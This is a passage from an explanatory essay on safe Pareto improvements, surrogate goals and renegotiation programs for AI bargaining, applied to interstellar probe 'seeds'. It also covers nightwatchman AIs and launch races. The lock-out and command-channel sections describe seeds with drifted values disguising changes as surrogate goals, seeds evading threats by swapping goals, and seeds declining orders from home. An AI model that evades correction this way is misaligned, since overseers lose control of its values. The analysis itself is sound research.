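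DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than a single improvement. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise the defaults apply. In the scheduling example, the first person could accept slot 1 and every outcome worse than slot 1 for both people. If the second person also accepts slot 1, the first gets 3. If not, the two may still find something better than no meeting.

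DiGiovanni and colleagues think the players needn't argue about the rule that picks the outcome, because a player who dislikes the rule can shrink its own set to get the result another rule would give. Choosing the rule is then more like agreeing on a programming language than dividing a prize.

How much each player gets depends on what it is willing to add to its set. An outcome is *efficient* if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no player has to end up with less than it would get from its least favorite efficient outcome. The pair of these lowest payoffs is the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the scheduling example it is 1 each, which is what each gets from slot 3. If two seeds can divide a star system in any way they like, the least favorite efficient outcome for each is that the other takes everything, so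 the guarantee is only 0, though that is still much better than the −100 from a war.

The proof shows that each player has a reason to enlarge its set. Whenever the players would otherwise reach an outcome that gives one of them less than its minimum, each player adds outcomes that give both at least their minimum. These additions give the other player no more than the larger of its minimum and what it would have got anyway. The other player can't use them to push for a better deal, so it has no reason to respond by offering less. If both players make such additions, their sets overlap at the minimum or somewhere better for both.

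The outcomes a player adds have to depend on the other player's program. An added outcome may allow a deal with one program that would otherwise have failed, but with another program the rule may pick it over an outcome the player prefers.

Players may not want to go beyond the minimum. If Alice also accepted outcomes that gave Bob more, Bob would have a reason to remove Alice's favorite outcomes from his own set, to force her towards his favorites. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary for a wider audience, gives an example with two countries that can split a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. Each country proposes only a fallback in which it gets the whole territory if it is nearly sure the other will accept. The guarantee then prevents the war, but it may not give either country any of the territory.

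The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 1994 that bargainers get at least this minimum if they know each other's strategies exactly. Yudkowsky's series of ever more wasteful counteroffers also secures it when both sides take part. The newer result shows that each side has a reason to take part while still unsure what the other will do.

The guarantee means that a launcher's seed never does worse than if it had given in completely. This is valuable if the main danger is a war or an executed threat. It is much less valuable if the counterpart would use the system for something the launcher finds horrifying, because the launcher's least favorite efficient outcome might then be nearly as bad as a war.

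Some kinds of SPI are harder to choose among than others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated random two-player games with three to nine options per player and treated the choice among SPIs as a separate bargaining problem. SPIs that give representatives new payoffs, as in the Demand Game, tended to be the easiest to choose among, but they existed in only about 6% of the generated games. Token games, in which a practice round decides what the players really do, produced an SPI in 9% of the generated games, or in 46% if the players could also pay each other. But payments tended to make the choice harder, because players who can transfer gains can also argue over them. Seeds that can transfer energy or metal to each other would therefore find SPIs more often but have more to disagree about.

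### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee is a theorem about idealized players. The table lists its main assumptions and how well they might describe two seeds. The application to seeds doesn't come from the paper.

| Assumption | Two seeds from distant launchers | Two seeds from one solar system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side can influence the other's choice of program | Plausible, if each launches before hearing of the other | Doubtful, because announcements arrive within hours |
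| Each can read the other's program, including how it would respond to other programs | Doubtful | Possible, if the launchers allow inspections |
| Both know all the payoffs | Doubtful | More plausible, but either may hide its costs |
| Neither expects the other to punish its willingness to renegotiate | Hard to judge | Easier to judge from past dealings |

Distance makes the first assumption easier to satisfy but most of the others harder. Even distant launchers might violate the first assumption if they reason alike, because a launcher could then treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. The theorem requires players to ignore such evidence or consider it negligible.

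DiGiovanni's agenda reports a weakness in the last assumption, crediting the researcher Lukas Finnveden. In the paper's second algorithm, which uses sets of acceptable outcomes, a player that makes the recommended additions offers the fallback to any program that uses the same kind of algorithm, however aggressively that program renegotiates. A counterpart therefore has little to lose by becoming more aggressive.

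The 40-or-60 game illustrates the danger. If its three peaceful outcomes are the only efficient ones, the guaranteed minimum is 40. Suppose a seed can count on 40 after any clash. Against a seed that demands 40, it gets 60 by demanding 60 but only 50 by demanding 40. Against a seed that demands 60, it gets 40 either way. Demanding 60 is never worse and sometimes better, so both seeds might as well demand 60 every time.

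The natural fix is to offer the fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder because of it. A counterpart that raised its demands would then lose the fallback that made raising them attractive. DiGiovanni thinks this should be straightforward but says that someone still has to confirm it formally.

### Two tests for an honest demand

A condition of this kind needs a standard for what the counterpart would otherwise have demanded. DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two. An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it demands what it would have demanded if the counterpart had refused the SPI. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse.

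An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse.

An invented case shows how this could happen. A launcher has to fix its seed's demand at 40 or 60. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the counterpart will take part in an SPI that raises the value of a clash from −100 to 0, and a 10% chance that the counterpart will demand 60, whether or not it takes part. A clash is then worth 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 100 = −10 on average. Demanding 60 is therefore worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 10 = 53, compared with 49 for demanding 40, so the launcher picks 60. If it had known that the counterpart would refuse the SPI, demanding 60 would have been worth only 44, and it would have picked 40.

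This seed demands 60 from everyone, so it treats a counterpart that joins the SPI no worse than one that refuses. That is the argument for participation independence. But if the seed meets a counterpart that refuses the SPI and demands 60, the two fight a real war that wouldn't have happened if the launcher had never heard of SPIs. Foreknowledge independence rules this out by ensuring that preparing for an SPI doesn't make conflict more likely with those who don't use one.

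DiGiovanni also gives provisional formal definitions. Let *pᵢ* be agent *i*'s original program, *f* the SPI, and *d* the demand a program makes. Both tests first require the SPI itself to leave demands alone:

*d*(*f*(*p*)*ᵢ*) = *d*(*pᵢ*)

Participation independence also requires *pᵢ* to be the program agent *i* would have chosen if the others had in fact used their original programs without the SPI. Foreknowledge independence also requires *pᵢ* to be the program agent *i* would have chosen if it had *believed* the others would use those original programs. When players choose without seeing each other's choices, as in the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, one player's choice can't respond to the other's, so their renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence.

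Researchers disagree about whether SPIs need to pass the stricter test. Some consider it important, but DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is unclear. It would also be harder to check whether an SPI passes. A counterpart that can read a seed's code can see how the seed treats those who refuse an SPI, but may not be able to tell what the launcher would have written if it had expected a refusal. A launcher could make this easier to show by letting a seed that already has a surrogate goal choose its own demands, so the order of decisions before launch matters.

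### Kovařík's objection

DiGiovanni traces the idea of foreknowledge independence partly to an objection by the researcher Vojta Kovařík. Kovařík argues that an SPI works fully as intended only if the people who use it and their representatives otherwise act as if SPIs didn't exist. Once they know that conflict has become less harmful, they have a reason to become more aggressive long before any particular negotiation starts.

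In Kovařík's example, a merchant's caravans meet armed bandits. If a caravan gives in, each side gets 3. If it resists, they fight and each side gets −2. In the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in, each side now gets 4, because nothing gets trampled. If it resists, it keeps its goods and gets 9, while the bandits get −1, which is better for them than a real fight.

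Taken by itself, the change is an improvement for both sides whatever the caravan does. But the merchant chooses the caravan's instructions, and the bandits choose whether to use the SPI. The merchant's payoff comes first:

| Merchant's instructions | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the merchant decides. Once they use it, the merchant does better by ordering the caravan to resist. The bandits then get −1, when they would have got 3 if nobody had thought of the SPI. If they can foresee this and visibly commit to coming armed, they will refuse the SPI, and the caravan will give in.

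Few people would complain if the bandits gave up and became farmers, so Kovařík also considers rangers who charge caravans for keeping the forest free of monsters. If the SPI makes this work unprofitable and the rangers leave, the merchant has to abandon the route too. The merchant then gets 0 and the rangers get 1, whereas each would have had 3 without the SPI.

Resistance will spread even if nobody plans it, provided that merchants' instructions vary at random and the more profitable ones become more common. A fleet of seeds could change in the same way. Suppose small differences in how firmly seeds bargain survive copying, and SPIs have made clashes do little damage. Firmer seeds might then win more systems, build more copies and gradually replace the others, even if their launcher wanted the original demands to stay fixed. Near-perfect copying would prevent this, but a seed that learns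 from experience could still become more aggressive.

Oesterheld replied that the people who developed SPIs already knew about this requirement, and that it is less unrealistic than Kovařík suggests. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the changed goals guide everything it does afterwards. The requirement is also easier to meet in an isolated dispute. For example, two people could send lawyers to negotiate for them, under contracts that pay the lawyers according to the payoffs in the new game. The lawyers might know that a clash would be harmless, but their fees would still give them a reason to treat it as harmful and no reason to listen to a client who asked them to be tougher.

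Oesterheld admits two gaps in this defence. A client might hire a more aggressive lawyer because of the SPI. And the requirement fails if someone plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and that plan changes many of their other decisions in the meantime. The second problem could easily arise with launchers. A launcher that expects surrogate goals to protect its seeds might spend decades building more seeds, aiming them at disputed systems and training them to be stubborn.

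Another commenter suggested that the caravan could commit to resisting exactly as often as it would have if all bandits were armed. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem, but didn't know how anyone could make such a commitment. A world where nobody had thought of SPIs might differ in many other ways, so it isn't clear what the caravan would have done in it. Kovařík thought the commitment more realistic for a very powerful AI, which might also discover SPIs without help. On this point the two sides of the debate largely agree about the theory, but disagree about how often real agents could make the commitment.

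### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld has raised a different difficulty, which DiGiovanni's agenda calls the *justification gap*. In the original framework, a new set of instructions qualifies as an SPI by comparison with the default, in which representatives play the true game as they see fit, and not with all the other instructions a launcher could give. In the earlier notation, the outcome Π(Γ*ˢ*) is guaranteed to be at least as good for everyone as Π(Γ), but some other game Γ* might be better for one player.

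For example, suppose again that a clash in the 40-or-60 game is worth 0 to the launchers and that seed B demands 60 in 1/15 of meetings. If A's launcher uses the SPI as intended, it expects 49.78. If it orders its seed always to demand 60, and B doesn't change, it expects 14/15 × 60 = 56. The SPI is better for A's launcher than the default, but always demanding 60 is better still. B's launcher can do the same calculation, and if both order their seeds always to demand 60, each gets 0.

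One way to close the justification gap is to find an SPI that improves on every strategy the players might have chosen, so that the case for it doesn't depend on a particular default. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues are meant to do this. If A's launcher prefers to demand 60 every time, it can use that as its default and add renegotiation to it. The players will still avoid the worst clashes, but A's launcher could choose the tougher default because it expects renegotiation. So even if this approach closes the gap, the launchers still need one of the independence tests.

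Oesterheld suggests that the agent first adopt its surrogate goal and only then consider any other commitments. By then it wants to avoid the surrogate loss, so ordering a demand of 60 no longer looks like a gain with no downside. This works only if the launcher really hands the later decisions over to the agent.

### What remains unsettled

The published guarantee covers players who choose at the same time, but one launcher may announce its rules before another decides. In unpublished work, the same researchers argue that, under stronger assumptions about beliefs, renegotiation can still be worthwhile for each side. Each player would keep the default it would have used if the others had refused to renegotiate, and would renegotiate only with players that do the same. DiGiovanni says they still need to check the argument more carefully, because a player who moves first may be able to influence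 what others commit to.

A seed might also benefit from refusing an SPI if seeds judge each other crudely. The argument that nobody will bargain harder assumes that each side studies the other's program in detail. But a seed might avoid looking closely for fear that this would make it exploitable, and rely instead on a simple fact, such as whether the other seed uses SPIs at all. A seed that refuses SPIs could then demand more from every seed that uses them, expecting those seeds to be less willing to fight.

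It is less clear that each side would choose an SPI when the players have private information. DiGiovanni and colleagues think their approach should extend to players who don't know each other's payoffs, perhaps by having programs reveal secrets only under agreed conditions, but they haven't shown this. They also point out that a player who moves first could reveal something about itself just by using a renegotiation program. Kovařík adds that an agent may turn down an SPI that would benefit it, to look tough and get a better offer next time. Seeds in neighbouring systems that expect to deal with each other for millions of years would have more reason than most to turn one down.

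The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. Outside guests stressed that researchers still need to clarify the basic concepts. DiGiovanni's agenda prioritizes working out what developers would have to do differently to satisfy each independence test, and whether they need to satisfy the stricter one at all.

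## What could be built into a seed before launch, and what should be left open?

A launcher with a finished seed has to choose the seed's bargaining rules before researchers have settled these questions. Suppose the seed is going to a star system 10,000 light years away, a rival may have sent one to the same place, and nobody can rule out an alien counterpart. The launcher could set the seed's demand in advance. It could instead give the seed a surrogate goal and let it choose its own demands, wrap the seed's strategy in a renegotiation program, or promise that the seed won't use certain weapons. The research behind these options is about AI developers and software agents, so what follows about seeds is inferred from that theory.

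### Four designs

| Design | What the launcher fixes | What the counterpart must verify | If the counterpart has no such device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand | The share the seed insists on | That the seed can't back down | A flexible counterpart gives way, and the seed gets its share |
| Surrogate goal, with demands left to the seed | What the seed fears besides real harm, and how much | That the seed really minds the surrogate loss | Threats can still move to the surrogate goal, but a clash of demands does as much damage as before |
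| Renegotiation program | The fallback offers and the conditions for using them | The program, including how it would treat other programs | The seed follows its default strategy, as if it had no fallback |
| Visible promise, such as disarmament | Which weapons the seed won't build or use | Only what the seed does | A one-sided promise may still help, but a mutual one lapses |

A fixed demand works best against a counterpart that hasn't fixed its own demand, but a renegotiation program has no effect unless both sides have one.

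A surrogate goal doesn't require the counterpart to have a matching device, but the counterpart has to believe that the seed has the goal. Baumann notes that we often judge what others care about from the group they belong to. In a fist fight, your opponent aims for your face because most people hate being punched there, and will probably keep doing so even if you claim to mind a tap on the chest more. A counterpart that has met other seeds may likewise assume that this one fears what they feared. This is another reason to give every seed in a fleet the same surrogate goal, because a guess based on the other seeds would then be right.

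Visible promises require the least of the counterpart, which doesn't have to inspect the seed's reasoning to check them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that almost any outside enforcement depends on such promises, since a court can punish only what somebody can detect. But launching a seed without a weapon proves little if it can build one from an asteroid a year after landing. The promise therefore has to cover everything the seed will ever make, and the counterpart has to be able to watch its factories.

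A launcher can combine these designs, because each limits a different kind of harm. For example, a seed with a fixed demand for 60% can also offer a less destructive way to settle any clash that the demand causes. The danger comes from forbidding the seed to discuss anything except that demand.

### A fallback that needs no call home

A seed can use a fallback offer without asking its launcher, because the launcher decides in advance and the seed only has to check whether the conditions hold. Suppose the launcher writes: "Demand 60%. If the two demands add up to more than 100% and the other side would accept the same fallback, leave the disputed part unused." When the seed meets a counterpart 20,000 years later, the two exchange programs by radio, work out what their defaults would do and compare fallbacks, even if neither launcher still exists.

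The launcher doesn't need to know who the counterpart will be or what it will demand. It can also leave its own seed's demand open, because the fallback improves on a clash whatever the two sides demanded. But if the seed chooses its demand on arrival, having a fallback must not lead it to demand more. The independence tests are meant to exclude this moral hazard.

Recognizing a suitable counterpart may be harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other perfectly, and leave imperfect conditions to future work. Two rivals from one solar system could agree on a standard format before launch. An alien program would almost certainly use a different format, and a seed that accepted only its own would mistake a willing counterpart for an unwilling one. The launcher could instead describe how a suitable counterpart behaves, for example "would accept the same fallback from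 an agent like you", and let the seed judge whether an alien program qualifies.

The two seeds also need a common rule for choosing among the outcomes both would accept, but they can settle on one after they meet, even as strangers. In an appendix, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a procedure in which each player submits a set of offers for each possible rule, and one arbitrarily chosen player names a rule. If the others agree, the offers for that rule take effect. Otherwise, the defaults apply. Nobody has a reason to object, since players can adapt their offers to any rule. A seed could therefore be launched without a rule and accept whichever one its counterpart names.

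### Why the surrogate goal should come first

The order in which a launcher makes these choices may matter as much as the choices themselves. Oesterheld advises adopting a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, discussing this advice, reports that surrogate goals arguably work only if they are adopted first.

A seed that already wants to avoid the surrogate loss when it sets its demands has a reason not to ask for too much, since that could provoke the loss. If the launcher sets the demands first, however, it can be as stubborn as it likes, and a counterpart that sees this has little reason to accept the surrogate goal.

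The Center says the order matters more if surrogate goals have to pass foreknowledge independence, the stricter of the two independence tests. It hasn't worked out which decisions developers would have to leave to an AI that already has its surrogate goal. For a launcher, the list might be long, since even the number of seeds and the weapons they carry affect how hard the seeds can bargain. A cautious launcher would install the surrogate goal in the AI that plans the whole program, years before installing anything in a seed. This would give a great deal of power to an AI that is motivated to avoid something its makers don't care about.

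### When one launcher commits first

Launchers will rarely choose their seeds' rules at the same time. One may publish its rules while the other is still deciding, and the proof that each side would choose to renegotiate doesn't cover that case.

In the 40-or-60 game, for example, launcher A might announce that its seed will demand 60 and that, if both seeds demand 60, it will use a fallback worth the same to each side. Launcher B hears this before it chooses.

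| Value of the fallback to each side | B's payoff if it demands 40 | B's payoff if it demands 60 | Likely result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback (war) | 40 | −100 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 45 | 40 | 45 | 45 |

If the fallback is worth 45 to B, B does better by forcing a clash, and A's generosity leaves A 15 worse off. A is safe as long as the fallback gives B less than the 40 it would get by conceding. This matches the Center's rough intuition for the published guarantee, which is that an agent doesn't encourage aggression if its fallback is no better for the other side than giving in completely.

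But A gets 60 in the first two rows with or without a fallback, so this kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI) doesn't remove the incentive to race to commit first. The SPI helps when both launchers have announced a demand for 60 before hearing from each other.

Much about this case is unknown. The Center speculates that advanced AIs might respond to the reasoning behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself. For example, B might refuse to honor A's demand for 60 if it concluded that A would have asked for only 40 without the fallback. If SPIs turn out to be harder to agree on when one side moves first, a launcher that waits too long and has to move second could lose the chance of one.

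A launcher could announce its fallback early and its demand late. Announcing the fallback early doesn't commit the launcher to a demand it might regret, so most of the usual argument against hasty commitments doesn't apply.

### Two kinds of lock-out

The Center calls it *lock-out* when an early choice removes the ability or the incentive to use an SPI later. In *incentive lock-out*, the agents could carry out an SPI, but at least one no longer wants to. A launcher could cause this by fixing an aggressive demand and then adding a surrogate goal, because rivals would see the surrogate goal as a way to make the aggression less risky. In *implementation lock-out*, an agent can't carry out the SPI. A security rule that forbids a seed to read any program from a stranger would do this, because the seed could never check a counterpart's fallback offer.

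The Center's own example of implementation lock-out is the ban on changing an AI's values without human approval, which would leave a distant seed unable to adopt a surrogate goal in time. The Center thinks that its suggested exception, for surrogate goals when the AI can't ask humans, would add very little risk that the AI's values go wrong. That is plausible for an AI in a data center, where the exception would apply only after a catastrophe. In a distant seed it would apply nearly all the time, and there are several ways to misuse it:

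- A seed whose values have drifted could call any change it wanted a surrogate goal.
- A seed could keep swapping its surrogate goal to escape threats, as in the example of spheres and glass cubes.
- A counterpart could jam the seed's radio, or set a deadline too short for any reply, so that the exception applied when it otherwise wouldn't.
- A counterpart could also talk the seed into a surrogate goal that is unusually cheap to threaten.

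A launcher can avoid most of these problems by approving changes to the surrogate goal before departure. It could install one surrogate goal, approve a short list of replacements and state the conditions for switching, such as a large change in the price of metal. The exception would then cover only changes within the list. The seed should also have to make any switch before a dispute begins, since a switch during one is hard to tell from an attempt to dodge a threat.

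This leaves out whatever the launcher failed to imagine. A broader exception would cover that too, but it would rely on the seed's judgment in the situations where a mistake or a trick is most likely. A launcher that most fears a catastrophic threat being carried out might accept that risk. It could require several stored copies of the seed's original mind to agree, and never allow a change to the original goals.

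The Center hopes to collect many lock-out scenarios and turn them into a checklist for AIs and the people who oversee them, but concedes that a checklist may not help much if most of the risk comes from commitment races. It adds that a conflict may start before anyone puts an SPI into effect, even if nobody has locked the SPI out. A seed that waits until arrival to work out its fallback runs this risk if the other side is already there and armed.

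### Who may send new orders?

A launcher could correct many mistakes after departure, but a seed that accepts corrections might also obey forged messages or a hostile later government.

The usual protection against forged orders is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key has to stay secret for as long as the seed accepts orders. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone steals or misuses it. A seed travelling at 99% of light speed can receive useful updates for about a century, so the total risk is about 1%. At half light speed, the launcher has 10,000 years to fix mistakes, but the risk rises to about 63%.

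If three independent institutions held separate keys and the seed required all three signatures, the 63% would fall to about 25%. But any one of them could block a vital correction by refusing to sign or by losing its key. The launcher could also close the channel on a fixed date, which would limit the danger but prevent it from sending corrections based on later discoveries.

The channel also matters to a counterpart. If the launcher can still use it to raise the seed's demands, those demands are controlled by someone who doesn't fear the surrogate loss, and the order of decisions before launch was pointless. A counterpart might also ignore the seed and pressure the people who hold the keys. So a seed with a surrogate goal should probably accept corrections to its maps and scientific knowledge but not orders to demand more.

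SPIs offer a way around part of the problem, though this is an extrapolation from the theory and not a published proposal. If a seed receives an order to demand 70%, it can't tell from the order alone whether the demand is wise, so it has to judge the order by who sent it. With a proposed SPI, the seed can examine the claim that each new outcome is at least as good for both sides as the one it replaces. If it can verify this, it hardly matters whether the proposal came from home, a forger or the counterpart.

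Checking that a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) may take a long time in large games, and the check can rest on assumptions about how the other side plays. A hostile sender could propose an SPI that gives nearly all the gain to itself, hoping that the seed won't look for a better one. It could also hide an attack in the file, so the seed should treat the proposal as a description and write its own code to implement it.

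### A guard on every probe

A seed that can't contact home might carry an AI to keep order. Forethought proposed in August 2026 that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", a name taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property. Forethought found the idea in a supplement to *AI 2040*, although it says others had thought of it before. *AI 2040* is a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

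The nightwatchman would be powerful enough to overcome anyone else in its star system. It would stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others, causing astronomical suffering or doing anything that could destroy the galaxy. No probe could leave the system without a copy of it. It would otherwise let people govern themselves, and could enforce contracts between star systems if both parties wanted that.

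A nightwatchman could solve several problems for seeds from the same solar system. It could inspect two seeds' programs and confirm to each that the other's surrogate goal is real. It could make the loser of a simulated war hand over the territory, and it could punish a seed that broke a promise to disarm. It would also prevent the worst default threats, because it forbids causing enormous suffering.

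It couldn't enforce anything on an alien counterpart that was strong enough to resist, and might have to bargain with it. Its rules would then be a weakness. They would tell the alien that the nightwatchman is there to prevent astronomical suffering, which suggests an obvious threat. So the nightwatchman may need a surrogate goal and a fallback offer of its own, and whoever designs it faces the same choices as any other launcher. (Forethought doesn't discuss this.)

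Forethought lists several drawbacks, including that the rules could lock in a mistake. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change may prevent moral and social progress, and bad actors will get around or rewrite rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. The proposal allows for later updates, for instance after a vote to forbid something new, but Forethought notes that warnings about new ways to destroy the universe probably won't be necessary, because science will be so advanced before expansion starts. That seems less reassuring for bargaining, since a launcher couldn't learn what an alien considers fair from any amount of science at home.

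Another danger is that if all nightwatchmen were identical, one flaw could affect every settled system. Using different designs would avoid this, but each new design is another chance to get something wrong. If every design had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design would leave a 1% chance that every nightwatchman fails. With ten designs, the chance that at least one design fails would be almost 10%. Using several designs is therefore safer if a failure does only local damage, but much more dangerous if a single failure can destroy everything.

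Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. To keep that number at 0.01 across the 4.1 billion galaxies within reach of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest fleet, the chance of a failure in each galaxy would have to be about 1 in 400 billion. Forethought thinks backups, error correction and formally verified software might one day make such reliability possible. It would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

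### Should launches wait?

Agreeing on those rules could take a long time. Forethought accepts that its plan might delay launches until people have reflected enough to choose the rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature. It thinks sending probes first and nightwatchmen later would be imprudent, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower nightwatchmen that arrived late. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could leave earlier because they don't pose this threat.

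Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes a more pessimistic case for waiting. Hostile self-copying machines might spread through a whole galaxy. So might *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would expand at the speed of light. A civilization with many independent star systems gives many actors the chance to start such a disaster. Stone argues that even if each actor is very unlikely to do so, somebody almost certainly will over enough time.

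In a comment on the post, Ord gives a simple model. Each century, each planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone's. Survivors can resettle a dead planet, so a second planet cuts the risk that everyone dies from about 10% per century to about 1%. That risk is lowest with about six planets. Beyond that, each new planet adds more risk than it removes, and with a million planets the risk is about 63% per century. The numbers are arbitrary, but the model shows how settlement could first reduce the risk and then increase it.

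Stone concludes that interstellar travel should be banned until somebody has solved this problem. The governance system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, and nobody should be able to overthrow or avoid it. It would have to know every route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering, watch for all of them and have the power to intervene. Stone admits that this sounds authoritarian and is close to a description of God. The system would also have to find new alien civilizations and either absorb them or work with them, which would involve the kind of bargaining SPIs are for.

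The researcher Lukas Finnveden doubts that interstellar travel would be so disastrous. If people learn to align AI with their intentions, very capable AIs will probably arrive well before interstellar settlement and have plenty of time to find solutions, such as AI monitors that travel with the settlers. Finnveden also thinks attackers are less likely than not to have the advantage in space, because they would have to concentrate a lot of energy on a small spot very far away, and defenders can spoil their aim by moving unpredictably. Stone agrees with much of this but still worries that someone will launch too hastily, perhaps because AI speeds up technology more than it improves our wisdom.

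A premature launch might be correctable. Stone expects early ships to be slow, so later ones could overtake them and bring the rules. For a target 10,000 light years away, a seed travelling at 99% of light speed could leave almost 9,900 years after one travelling at half light speed and still arrive first. But if the first seed also travels at 99%, an equally fast pursuer will never catch it. Having rules in place would therefore matter most before the first very fast launch.

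### The pressure to launch first

The most practical objection to waiting is that someone else may act first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unclaimed resources within the solar system and make that lead permanent. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that nothing on Earth could compete with a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the Sun, and that its owner would control the future. Such a swarm would also power the launches, so the pressure to act first could begin long before any seed is ready.

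In another invented example, two launchers get 50 each if both wait and agree on rules. If one launches while the other waits, the first gets 90 and the other 10. If both launch at once, each gets 20. Launching is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both launch and get 20 each instead of 50.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it can help if each side promises to wait as long as the other does. If each can see the other's preparations and respond at once, launching first gives a payoff of about 20 instead of 90, so waiting is better. The promise fails if either side can launch in secret, or if a lead of a few days is enough to claim everything worth having. A launcher system that takes decades to build would be hard to hide, but a few small probes might not be.

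With more than two launchers, one that refuses to wait can spoil an agreement to delay. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* notes that serious delays sometimes require more international agreement than anyone can achieve, because companies want to profit from space and governments worry that their adversaries will dominate it. It describes settling some questions in advance, such as how to divide property and restrict weapons in space, as especially promising. If launchers agreed beforehand on who gets which star systems, their seeds would have far fewer disputes, and that agreement could survive even if nobody agreed to delay.

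*AI 2040* imagines permanent property rights in space, and *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that these would forever preserve the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI. People who expect to lose under such a division of the stars in advance would have a reason to launch before it took effect.

A reader of Forethought's proposal suggests a more gradual approach, in which everyone's resources within the solar system would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what had gone wrong. People would have their full share of a Dyson swarm after about seven steps. Launchers could use the pauses to let prototype seeds bargain over real asteroids, with fallback offers and surrogate goals in place. Messages within the solar system take only hours, so the launchers would have to cut the prototypes off from home and from each other until they arrived in order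 to imitate a meeting between strangers.
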